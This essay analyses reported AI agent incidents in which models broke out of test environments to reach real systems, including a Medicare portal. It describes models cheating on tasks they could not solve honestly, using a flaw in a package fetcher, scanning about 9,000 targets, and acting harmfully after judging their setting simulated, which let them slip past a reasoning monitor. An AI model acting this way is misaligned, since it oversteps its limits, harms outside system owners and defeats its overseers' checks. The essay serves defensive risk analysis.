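Almost all the model incidents happened only because the model attempted something it should not have and some system let it succeed. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* likewise describes minor operational mistakes that allowed internet access and tasks so hard that the models tried to cheat.

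Treating the two conditions separately gives a simple formula.

```
expected intrusions = runs × P × M

P   share of runs with an open path to a real system
M   share of those runs in which the model takes it
```

Anthropic's July review found intrusions in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The product of P and M is therefore tiny, but M itself need not be. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The intrusions were probably rare mainly because few runs combined a real opening with a task that the model could not solve honestly.

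Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 100,000 runs have an open path and the model attacks in 80% of those, causing eight intrusions. Replacing it with a model that attacks 30% of the time would reduce this to three. Keeping the old model but closing nine of the ten paths would reduce it to 0.8, and doing both would reduce it to 0.3. Closing paths helps more in this example, but replacing the model would help more if the operator could find only half of the paths.

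Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated, but it considers secure infrastructure only one of several necessary defences. Isolation is not enough on its own because it depends on software, which has its own flaws. In OpenAI's case, the environment was isolated except for a program that fetched packages, and the models found a flaw in that program.

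Monitoring can help when isolation fails. Anthropic found in tests that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, and that the checks in one of its coding products would have blocked two of them. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the target as simulated. These safeguards were off during the exercises, and companies that run their own model servers may have no equivalent.

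An agent can also make a minor flaw matter more. Security teams usually give low priority to flaws that an attacker can use only from inside the machine. Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw that lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine typically scores 7.8, which is high but not critical. An agent that runs code on the machine as part of its job already has that inside access. Similarly, an agent that runs inside an internal network already has the access needed to use the internal-network flaws that Datadog's method downgrades.

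A model's persistence may also expose weaknesses too obscure or tedious for most people to find. A human intruder who hits an obstacle on an unimportant system will usually move on to an easier one. In Anthropic's incidents, each run lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work, and one model scanned about 9,000 targets when it could not reach the one in its exercise.

Agents may also try systems that few criminals would bother with. The Medicare portal held non-sensitive statistics, so a thief had little to gain from it. The agent was there because someone had asked it to research medical spending. Operators who prioritize fixes by who would want to attack a system could therefore misjudge the risk.

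After the breach, the Australian government decided to retire its vulnerable old systems faster, according to The Queenslander's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026). This would remove openings for human attackers as well as agents. It is unclear whether it would have prevented the Medicare breach, because OpenAI's description does not indicate whether the flaw was in outdated software or in the agency's own code.
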